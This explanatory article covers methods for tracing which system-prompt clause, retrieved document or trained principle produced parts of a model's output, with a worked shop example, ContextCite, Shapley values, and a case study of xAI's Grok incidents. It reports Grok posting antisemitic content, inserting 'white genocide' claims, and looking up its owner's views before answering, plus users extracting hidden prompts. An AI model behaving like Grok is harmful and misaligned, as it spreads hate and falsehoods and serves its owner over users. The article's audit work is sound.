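# Tracing which instruction or principle produced each part of a language model's output

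## What it means for an instruction to produce part of an answer

A language model's answer draws on instructions from the company that runs the service, documents that a search program has fetched, the user's own words, and the text the model learned from in training. Attribution means identifying which of these produced a given part of the answer. Auditors rely on it to check whether a model follows its rules, and it also comes up in disputes over why a model wrote something. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for separate techniques, one that finds evidence for a statement and one that finds what caused a model to make it.

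A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these next-token probabilities,

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

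where $x$ is the input and $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$. Each token the model writes therefore becomes input for the tokens after it, a fact that complicates attribution further on.

The system prompt is text that the operator (the business running the service) places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. It consists of separable instructions, or clauses. Lawfare quoted one clause from the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, an instruction to leave out bullet points, headers and bold text when a person asks for minimal formatting. Many services also use retrieval, in which a search program looks for documents relevant to the question and pastes them into the input.

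A constitution, which some developers call a model spec, is a developer's written statement of the principles its model should follow. It works mainly through training. Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude to generate example conversations and rank possible responses, then trains future models on both. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that the document is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Willison also describes how Richard Weiss got Opus 4.5 to reproduce a version of the text that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that the model's behaviour might not always match its ideals. Attribution is harder for trained principles because anyone with access to the input can delete a clause from a system prompt and rerun the same model, but nobody can delete a principle that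 way after the model has been trained on it.

### A shop assistant's answer, phrase by phrase

Take an invented online shoe shop. The system prompt of its assistant has four clauses: be warm, never promise refunds, stay under 80 words, and cite the policy page. A customer writes, "My boots came last week and they pinch. Can I get my money back?" The search program fetches a page titled "Returns and Exchanges", which reads: "Customers may return unworn items within 45 days of delivery. We refund the purchase price once our warehouse has inspected the item." The assistant answers:

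> I'm so sorry the boots pinch! You can return them within 45 days of delivery if they're unworn, and our returns team will handle the rest. This style tends to run narrow, so a half size up may be more comfortable. The full terms are on our Returns and Exchanges page.

The phrase "45 days" is the easiest to trace. It comes from the retrieved page, and without that page a model might guess 30 days, a common return window, but would be unlikely to guess 45. "Unworn" is harder to trace. The word is on the page, but so many shops set the same condition that the model could have produced it from its training alone.

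The closing sentence needs both the citation clause and the retrieved page. Without the clause, the model would probably give the terms and stop there, and without the page, it would have no title to cite. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a paper on models that read both images and text, sorts such cases by comparing the model's answer to both inputs with its answer to each input alone. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, that input was decisive. If both do, either would have sufficed, and if neither does, the model needed the combination, as with the page title here. If the customer had added "I know I have 45 days", either that remark or the page would have been enough to produce "45 days" in the answer. Deleting only one of them would change nothing, so a test that removes one source at a time would miss the influence of both. This is called overdetermination.

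The warmth clause may have added only "so" and the exclamation mark to "I'm so sorry the boots pinch!", even though the whole sentence seems to follow from it. The customer had mentioned the pinching boots, and chat models tend to apologise to unhappy customers without any instruction to do so.

The sentence "This style tends to run narrow" traces to nothing in the input. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use "source" for any piece of the input that could receive credit, whether a document, a sentence or a single word. They want a good method to credit no source when a statement comes from training. That is the right result here, but an empty attribution looks the same whether the claim reflects training data about these boots or has no basis.

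Two clauses don't correspond to any particular phrase in the answer. The length limit applies to the whole answer, which is 56 words long and might have been that length anyway. The refund prohibition is harder to trace. The customer asked about money and the retrieved page promises a refund after inspection, but the answer never mentions money. If the clause worked, it kept a sentence out of the answer. An attribution score is a number that estimates how much one source influenced a chosen part of the output, so it can't be applied to a missing sentence.

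### Rescoring and regenerating

Ablation means removing one or more sources and measuring what changes, which can be done in two ways. Rescoring keeps the original answer and recomputes its probability without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this for a whole answer or any stretch of it, and report the drop in log-probability. In an invented example, if "45" had a probability of 0.92 with the returns page and 0.01 without it, the drop is $\ln 0.92 - \ln 0.01 \approx 4.5$. If removing the warmth clause lowered the probability of "sorry" from 0.88 to 0.81, the drop is about 0.08, which is negligible.

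Regenerating has the model write new answers from the reduced input instead of rescoring the original one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains that an investigator may have to do this because rescoring needs the model's token probabilities, and many commercial services return only text. The paper then compares the new text with the old using a similarity measure, such as the closeness of two numerical summaries of meaning. On summarization and question answering, some of these text-only measures gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, so an outside party may not lose much by lacking the probabilities.

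Rescoring can still register a large change when the answer's meaning stays the same. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that puts the moon's diameter at "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source makes the model write "3,475,000 meters" instead, the probability of the original words may change a lot, but a comparison of meanings would show no change. Their sources are training documents, but the same thing can happen with a clause in a system prompt. Rescoring can also miss an effect. If the assistant had repeated "45 days" in its last sentence, the second mention would remain highly probable without the returns page, because the model could copy the number from its own earlier sentence, which rescoring leaves in place.

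The best way to test the refund clause is to regenerate the answer with and without it. Suppose none of 20 answers generated with the clause promises a refund, but 13 of 20 generated without it do. The clause would then be preventing a promise in about two-thirds of conversations. Rescoring the original answer would give at most a hint of this. Without the clause, the probability of "our returns team will take it from there" might fall a little because the model would put some probability on a promise instead, but we couldn't tell from that drop which words the clause had kept out.

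How the investigator removes the clause matters too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and note that this is a design choice. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, replaces the clause with a neutral placeholder of equal length so that everything else stays in place. When Zhu tried both methods on ten matched clauses, the verdicts agreed on six, which was no better than chance. Ten clauses is a small sample, but the result is a reason to check what, if anything, the investigator put in a clause's place before accepting that the clause had no effect.

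### Compliance, support and influence

People often confuse three questions about a model's output. Answering one doesn't answer the others. The first is whether the output complies with a clause. The second is whether a source supports the output by giving evidence that it is true. The third is whether the source influenced the output, meaning that without the source the model would have answered differently or would have had a different probability of giving the same answer.

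Compliance is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to read too much into. The shop assistant stayed under 80 words, but a model that writes short answers by habit would have done the same without the limit. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of habitual compliance inflates the scores of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. They scored 12 models on 256 individual rules and looked separately at the rules that go against what models do by default. To identify these defaults, they reran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld, and used existing human labels where that evidence was missing. The models complied 72.1 to 85.9 percent of the time across all rules, and 66.1 to 78.6 percent of the time on rules against their defaults. All 12 models did worse on the rules against their defaults.

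The size of that gap, 5.8 points on average, is somewhat uncertain because a language model helped judge 86.8 percent of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62.1 percent of a small sample. The direction still looks solid, since all 12 models showed the gap on the verdicts that came from purely mechanical checks, where it averaged 13 points.

Zhu separates compliance from influence one clause at a time. Adherence is the share of answers that pass a check for the clause. The clause's effect is that share minus the share that still pass once the placeholder has replaced it:

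$$B_C = A_C - \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{clause replaced}).$$

In the invented refund test, all 20 answers with the clause avoid promising a refund, so adherence is 1.0. Without the clause, 7 of 20 also avoid it, or 0.35, so the effect is 0.65. Zhu would call this clause "adopted". A clause with high adherence and an effect near zero is "redundant", as "be warm" probably is. If half the answers kept to 80 words with the limit in place and almost none did without it, the limit would be "underpowered", meaning that it raises adherence but not enough. A clause that the model neither follows nor responds to is "inert", and one that makes its own violation more frequent is "adverse". Zhu's experiments used Python programming tasks, where a short program can check each clause. No such program exists for warmth, so an auditor would first have to decide what counts as passing. The method handles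 prohibitions without change, because "contains no promise of a refund" is as checkable as "contains a link".

Support is a relation between a statement and a text. Worledge and colleagues observe that if a different model had produced the same output, the same sources would still support it. They call the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. Their contributive sources are training documents; Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the idea to text in the input. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) shows how support can exist without influence. A model gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and correctly cites a document containing that fact, but it may have already known the answer and attached the document afterwards, which is called post-rationalization. The citation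 would look the same if the model had used the document.

A source can also influence a statement without supporting it. If the assistant had misread the returns page and written "within 45 days of purchase", the page would have caused the sentence while giving no evidence for it. A search for supporting text would find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue for tracing causes because doing so leads back to the passage the model misread. A statement can also have support and still break an instruction. The returns page clearly supports "We'll refund you once the warehouse has checked the boots", but the sentence violates the system prompt.

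*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a piece of information influenced a model's answer. The test applies to information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion, and regenerates the model's answer four times without it. If the model originally gave the suggested answer, the suggestion counts as influential when at most one of the four new answers matches it, and as not influential when at least three do. Two matches leave the case unscored. By this rule, information that merely reinforces what the model would have said anyway has no influence, however heavily the model drew on it internally. That is a defensible definition, though a lawyer asking whether a document "played a role" might use a different one. For a prohibition such as "never promise refunds", which only rules some answers out, Zhu's before-and-after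 comparison is a better fit.

### The Attribution Contract

An analyst who takes "produce" to mean "influence" still has choices to make. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until those choices are explicit. An Attribution Contract states five of them, whose initials spell SCOPE: the score being explained (such as a probability or its logarithm), the conditioning (what stays fixed during the analysis), the output to be explained, the process by which the model generates text, and the eligible features (the pieces of text that may receive credit).

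Nguyen's example is a translation. The prompt asks for "The dog is black." in French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir." An analyst could explain this output under at least three contracts:

| | Local next-token | Prompt-conditioned | Span-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of the whole sentence |
| Conditioning | nothing stays fixed | "Le chien est" stays fixed | the French sentence stays fixed |
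| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | left to right | left to right | left to right |
| Eligible features | the prompt and "Le chien est" | the prompt | the prompt |

Under the local contract, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. When those three words are held fixed and excluded from receiving credit, the credit moves to "black". Both results are correct. The mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, is to read the local result as an explanation of the prompt's effect. A shop manager could easily make this mistake when checking whether the returns page led the assistant to call the boots narrow. A local analysis of "narrow" might give most of the credit to "tends to run", the assistant's own words just before it, and the manager might conclude that the page had no effect. That could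 be true, but the local analysis doesn't show it.

Nguyen measured how much credit each part of the context receives when OLMoE, a small open model, answers 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. The measurements used Integrated Gradients, which moves the input step by step from a blank baseline to its real value and adds up how strongly each token affects the score along the way. Under the local contract, the model's own generated tokens received 29 percent of the attribution mass, which is the total credit ignoring plus and minus signs. The question received 25 percent and the system prompt 10 percent. The remaining 36 percent went to the formatting tokens that mark where each part of the conversation begins and ends.

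Fixing the generated tokens removed their share and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.63, and on average only 56 percent of the top five tokens stayed the same. Switching between a probability and its logarithm also changed the ranking of prompt tokens, with a correlation of just 0.47 between the two versions, even though both measures always rank candidate words identically.

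These percentages come from one method applied to one small model with very short answers, and they would be different for a long system prompt and a 500-word reply. They are also a poor guide to influence. More than a third of the credit went to tokens with no content, so a system prompt with 10 percent of the credit could still have determined the answer. In other settings, too, the analyst needs to ask which contract a figure describes. For a whole answer, Nguyen has the analyst rescore the original text and counts regenerated answers as evidence about a different contract. Two auditors could therefore test the same refund clause, one by rescoring and the other by regenerating, and report different figures without either making an error.

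There are three kinds of methods for finding influence. The most direct removes text from the input and measures how the output changes. Another reads the model's internals. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) did this with a 12-paragraph system prompt in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. For each of eight questions, the targeted paragraph received more credit than it did for a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. The easiest method is to ask the model what it relied on. The reply, called a self-attribution, is also generated text, so someone still has to check it. Zhou and colleagues check it by removing the information the model said it used and regenerating the answer.

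## How xAI traced Grok's July 2025 posts to lines in a prompt

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used ablation to explain why its chatbot Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X. X users can tag Grok in a thread to get a public reply. On 8 July, according to CBS News, Grok named a person in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and wrote of her surname, "Every damn time". A troll seems to have invented the person. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) traces the phrase to an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and elsewhere it called itself MechaHitler. Members of Congress wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator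 Hickenlooper, 2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. On the evening of 8 July, xAI deleted posts and paused Grok's replies.

Over the next few days xAI and Musk blamed several different things. xAI first referred to updating the model "where training could be improved". On 9 July Musk blamed what users typed, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI blamed lines in Grok's prompt. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), Musk complained the same day that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning from training. xAI described a test only for the explanation that blamed the prompt.

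### The three operative lines

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that runs before the model added "deprecated instructions", which were no longer supposed to be in use. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible and named three "operative lines".

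| Operative line | Effect in xAI's statement that fits it best |
|---|---|
| "You tell it like it is", with no fear of offending "people who are politically correct" | Replies containing "unethical or controversial opinions" |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", and reflect them in the reply | Grok reinforced leanings already present in the thread, including hate speech, and put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing |
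| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post contains | Grok ignored its "core values" in some cases to make the reply engaging |

The table's pairing of lines with effects is partly guesswork. xAI listed the effects under all three lines together and tied only one effect to a particular instruction, which it quoted as "follow the tone and context", a paraphrase of the second line. xAI attributed no separate effect to the first line, and described the controversial opinions in that row as a by-product of trying to be engaging.

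The mechanism is believable. If a thread contains hateful posts, an instruction to match its tone makes a hateful reply more likely, and that reply then becomes part of the thread. *No Grok No*, an essay posted on LessWrong the day after the incident, describes a similar spiral, in which the model predicts what the writer of its earlier output would write next.

But xAI didn't say how many replies it generated for each test, or what share were offensive with and without each line. It also didn't say whether it removed the lines one at a time or in combination, which threads it used, who judged the replies, or whether it deleted the lines or replaced them with neutral text.

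xAI also had more than three lines to choose from. The page *Groks instructies* reproduces a longer list of added instructions, including to mention any news related to the post, to be "extremely skeptical", and to be a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is slang for saying what one thinks regardless of approval). The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* also reports the "maximally based" wording. xAI left that line out of the three operative lines, though most readers would probably suspect it among the first. The line may have had no effect, or another line may have duplicated its effect. A test that removes one line at a time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

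### Why removing one line at a time can mislead

Suppose that xAI had tested only two lines, A and B, on the same hostile threads and counted offensive replies. With neither line the rate is 2 percent, and with both it is 62 percent. All the rates here are invented. Two quite different situations fit them:

| Lines in the prompt | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2% | 2% |
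| A only | 60% | 5% |
| B only | 60% | 5% |
| A and B | 62% | 62% |

Leave-one-out ablation removes one line at a time from the full prompt. If either line is enough, removing A or B alone lowers the rate from 62 to 60 percent. An auditor who ran only this test would conclude that neither line was responsible, although together they raise the rate by 60 points. This is overdetermination, the same problem as with the shoe shop customer who had already mentioned the 45 days. If both lines are needed, removing either one lowers the rate to 5 percent, so each line appears to account for 57 of the 60 points. The two effects add up to 4 points in the first case and 114 in the second.

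An investigator could also start from a prompt with neither line and add one. Each line then has an effect of 58 points if either is enough, but only 3 points if both are needed, so this design could miss the lines' influence in the second case. The phrase "multiple ablations" could refer to either design or both.

The Shapley value combines them. It comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. Here, one lists every order in which the lines could go into the prompt, records how much the rate rises when a given line goes in, and averages those rises over all the orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ lines and $v(S)$ is the rate of offensive replies when only the lines in $S$ are present, the value for line $i$ is

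$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the lines in $S$ come before line $i$. With two lines there are two orders, each with weight one half. For line A,

$$\text{either is enough: }\tfrac12(60-2)+\tfrac12(62-60)=30,$$

$$\text{both are needed: }\tfrac12(5-2)+\tfrac12(62-5)=30.$$

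Line B also gets 30. The values now add up to the 60 points that the lines produce together, which is the method's main attraction, but they are the same in two situations that need different repairs. An engineer has to delete both lines if either is enough, whereas deleting one lowers the rate to 5 percent if both are needed. Blame differs too. If two employees had each written one line, either could have caused the outbreak alone in the first column of rates, but neither could have in the second.

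The interaction, $v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$, also distinguishes the two situations. It is −56 points where the lines duplicate each other and +54 where they depend on each other. For so few lines, though, it is simpler to publish the whole table. Three lines have eight combinations, so xAI could have included all eight percentages in its post. Each additional line doubles the number of combinations. Ten lines have 1,024, so researchers use shortcuts such as removing lines at random and fitting a surrogate model to the results.

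The table would also have to include the number of replies used to calculate each percentage. Twenty replies per condition are enough to detect a fall from 62 to 5 percent, but far too few to distinguish 62 from 60 percent, since the expected count is about 12 offensive replies in both cases. A two-point gap would reach twice its standard error only with nearly 5,000 replies per condition. If removing a line produced no visible change, the line could therefore have been harmless, another line could have produced the same behavior, or the sample could have been too small.

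The choice of threads matters at least as much. Two of the three operative lines direct Grok towards the post it is answering, so the thread is also a source of the output. On friendly threads, all eight combinations might give a rate near zero. On threads full of hate speech, the rate could be high even without the lines if the model tends to go along with users, as Musk had suggested. xAI wrote that "certain user prompts" might lead to such replies, which implies that the effect depended on the thread.

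### The edit of May 2025

xAI had a much easier case to trace two months earlier. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* quotes its reply to a question about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, which gave a statistic and then immediately discussed attacks on South African farmers. On 15 May, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

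Outsiders had already inferred most of this from the replies. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, suspected the system prompt. He told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions and taken longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the system prompt, but thought that careless fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could have made the model apply a new pattern everywhere.

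Leave-one-out works well in a case like this. Without the edit, a baseball answer would almost never turn to South African farmers, and it is hard to think of another clause that would have produced the same digression. Removing the edit should therefore remove the behaviour, and Grok did stop within hours.

In another reply from that month, Grok expressed scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to the congressional letter, xAI blamed an unauthorized modification for that as well. The explanation is weaker here because an instruction about South Africa doesn't obviously lead to Holocaust denial. To show that it did, xAI would have had to ask Grok the same question repeatedly with and without the edit.

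### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

The day after the Hitler posts, xAI released Grok 4, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it and answered "Israel". Willison then got the model to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, though the prompt contained an instruction to look for sources representing all parties.

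Willison's best guess was that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide when asked for its own because it could identify itself as Grok 4, built by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner. The wording of the question also seemed to matter. When Willison asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Changing the wording is a small ablation of the user's words, but one run per wording is weak evidence because the same question can give different results. Another user reported a run in which Grok responded to the original question by searching for its own past statements, then answered "Palestine".

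On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation as Willison: the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. A related fault came from text the model retrieved. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web and found the meme about it calling itself MechaHitler.

No line in the system prompt told Grok to consult Musk, so there was no obvious line to remove. The prompt did open by identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. An investigator could have deleted that line, repeated the question a few hundred times and counted the searches for Musk. A large drop would have supported the identity explanation, but the lack of a drop would have been harder to interpret, since the model could have learned in training who built it. xAI reported no such test. It added a line requiring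 answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Even if that line worked, that would reveal little about the cause, because an explicit ban can suppress a habit whatever its origin.

xAI itself seems to have regarded the line as a stopgap. A comment in the updated prompt, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes, said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". That fits the view of the engineer Tim Kellogg, whom SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025) quotes as saying that earlier oddities had come from prompt changes but this one seemed "baked into the core of Grok".

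### What outsiders could check

In February 2025, X users had traced an earlier Grok problem on their own to its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI confirmed the change and reversed it. After the May incident, the company began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

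In July, people first checked the published prompt. They found a recent instruction that told Grok to be willing to make "politically incorrect" claims if it could back them up, and many blamed it. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, said a change in training was a likelier explanation than a system prompt. *No Grok No* asserts that the same line would have produced nothing like Grok's posts in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. xAI deleted the line after the posts but evidently didn't consider it the cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* shows it back in the revised prompt, now with a demand for empirical evidence.

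The outsiders had been searching an incomplete record. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the "tell it like it is" line is missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating the published prompts by hand, and Willison argued that they should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. The public has only xAI's account as evidence of the line's wording and of its presence in Grok's input on 8 July.

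Some evidence from outside the company supports xAI's explanation. *No Grok No* notes that, by all reports at the time, only the public @grok account went wrong, while the private Grok tab behaved normally. If both ran the same model, the difference must lie in what surrounded it, such as the added instructions or the threads on X. But they may not have run the same model. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read relays a suggestion by the AI tester Wyatt Walls that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it.

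The evidence makes it likely that the added text contributed to the posts, but it doesn't support xAI's assertion that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". An ablation changes the prompt and keeps the model fixed, so it measures the prompt's effect on that particular model. The same lines might have had little effect on a model trained more firmly against hate speech. Musk's complaint about the foundation model is also compatible with the ablations, because the posts may have required both the added lines and a model susceptible to them.

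Outsiders could have gone further by running the experiment themselves. The New York Times did something similar with the prompts xAI had published, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's developer API, using system prompts from various dates. By 11 July, the prompt updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Because the reporters swapped whole prompts, their results show the effect of each version but not of individual lines.

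Anyone with the same access could have added the three operative lines to the published prompt in all eight combinations and counted the offensive replies. A high rate would have been good evidence that the lines were enough to cause such posts, but a low rate would have shown little, because the tester would have been guessing at the model version, the rest of the input and the threads, some of which xAI had deleted. *No Grok No* warns that posts on X can also contain instructions that readers don't see, so a screenshot of a thread may leave out part of what the model received. xAI has since discontinued Grok 3, which makes a faithful rerun even harder.

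xAI could have supplied what was missing. The members of Congress who wrote to the company on 21 July asked what testing it did before updates, whether it had seen warning signs, and what checks it had introduced after May. They didn't ask for the results of the ablations.

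## How ContextCite estimates influence by random removal

An investigator can test all eight combinations of keeping or removing three suspect lines, but a context of 98 sentences has $2^{98}$ combinations, about $3\times10^{29}$. In 2024 Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite, which estimates the influence of every sentence from as few as 32 of these combinations, drawn at random. LIME, a 2016 method, explains a classifier's decision by blanking out random parts of its input, and ContextCite adapts it to models that write text. Later researchers have mostly kept the idea and worked on the cases where it fails or takes too much computation.

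### From random removals to scores

The investigator splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences. ContextCite removes each source independently with probability 1/2, so a typical ablation removes about half of the context. It records the ablation as a list $v$, with a one for each source kept and a zero for each source removed. It always keeps the user's question.

ContextCite then rescores the original answer, or any single statement in it, by computing its probability $f(v)$ under each ablation. The same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

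Probabilities are awkward to model as a sum of effects, because the sum can go above 1 or below 0. ContextCite therefore converts them to log-odds, which can take any value:

$$g(v)=\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}.$$

It then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources kept:

$$\hat g(v)=b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_dv_d.$$

The intercept $b$ is the predicted log-odds with no sources at all. Each coefficient $w_j$ is the predicted change from including source $j$, and it serves as that source's attribution score. To find the coefficients from $n$ ablations, ContextCite uses a standard technique called LASSO, which minimizes

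$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i)-\hat g(v_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|,\qquad \lambda=0.01.$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes nonzero coefficients, so sources with little effect tend to get a score of exactly zero.

Suppose the shoe shop's assistant writes "You can return them within 45 days", and the retrieved page has three sentences: the return rule, a line about the returns team, and the shop's opening hours. Let the intercept be −4 and the sentences' coefficients be 5, 0.5 and 0, in that order.

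| Sentences kept | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all three | −4 + 5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| all but the returns team | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| all but the return rule | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| none | −4.0 | 0.02 |

An attribution score measures a change in log-odds, not a share of the answer. The returns-team line always adds 0.5 to the log-odds, but this raises the answer's probability by 9 percentage points when the return rule is present and by only about 1 when it isn't.

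Thirty-two measurements can be enough to estimate 98 coefficients if most of the coefficients are zero, because the number of ablations needed then grows roughly with $k\log d$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter and $d$ is the total number of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether few sources matter by removing sentences one at a time and counting those that changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95 percent of statements, the count was at most 11 in news summaries and at most 6 in answers to questions. These counts may be too low where the context states a fact twice, because removing one of the sentences leaves the other in place.

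In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about January weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article. After 32 ablations, a sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula scored 58.1, one about McMurdo Station scored 33.9, and the next highest, about low precipitation, scored 3.06. The effect of removing the top two sentences together was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as the formula assumes.

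### How well the scores predict

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attribution scores by two measures. One is the top-$k$ drop, which is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the investigator removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources. In the shoe shop example, removing the return rule gives a top-1 drop of $\ln 0.82-\ln 0.03\approx 3.3$. A method that wrongly ranked the returns-team line first would get a drop of only about 0.1.

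The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the sources. The investigator draws new random ablations and ranks them by the sum of the scores of the sources each one keeps. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the ranking by actual probability, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. If a method ranks four ablations correctly except for two swapped neighbors, its LDS is $1-\frac{6\cdot 2}{4\cdot 15}=0.8$.

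The main experiments used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples each from three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). ContextCite competed with four simpler methods:

- removing one source at a time
- adding up the model's attention weights
- measuring how sensitive the answer's probability is to small changes in each token's numerical representation
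- comparing the meaning of each source with that of the statement

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods, and it improved further with more ablations, up to 256. Removing one source at a time gives the best possible top-1 drop by definition, so ContextCite could at best match it on that measure. But that method needs a run for every source, and the TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, though only attention and similarity of meaning were compared with it.

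These averages hide a good deal of variation. The paper also plots predicted against actual log-odds for 16 randomly chosen examples from each of three datasets, using 256 ablations. The correlations were as follows:

| Dataset | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| TyDi QA | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The correlation was below 0.5 for two of the 16 Natural Questions examples, so an auditor explaining one particular answer can't assume that it is a typical case.

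### Repeated facts and broken sentences

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. For example, suppose two sentences both give the 45-day limit, and the log-odds of the answer are 2 if either is present and −4 if neither is. Adding one sentence raises the log-odds by 6 if the other is absent and by 0 if the other is present. Over random ablations, these effects average to a coefficient of 3 for each sentence. This is better than removing one sentence at a time, which would score both at zero, as usually happens with overdetermination.

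But each further copy halves the score. With five copies, a sentence matters only when the coin flips remove the other four, which happens one time in 16, so its coefficient is about 0.4. There is also a 36 percent chance that none of 32 ablations removes all five copies, in which case the surrogate would show no influence.

Something like this may have happened in one of the paper's examples. Llama-3-8B said that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, and the article's opening sentence, which says so, scored only 0.0391. The score could be low because the model knew the fact from training, or because the article also links Askin to the party elsewhere.

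The paper sensibly advises users to set aside a few ablations and compute the LDS before trusting the scores. But the LDS only checks rankings, so it can be high even when the predictions are inaccurate. In the example with two copies, the surrogate's predictions are wrong by 1.5 log-odds for every combination, yet the rank correlation over the four combinations is 0.82. Comparing the predicted and actual log-odds directly would reveal the error.

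A better remedy is to add terms for combinations of sources. The formula $-4+6v_1+6v_2-6v_1v_2$ fits the two-copy example exactly. *SPEX* (2025) searches for such terms among more than 1,000 input features, using techniques from error-correcting codes. It predicted more accurately than other methods on three datasets, but it can fail if many combinations matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025) searches for the same kind of terms with fewer runs of the model.

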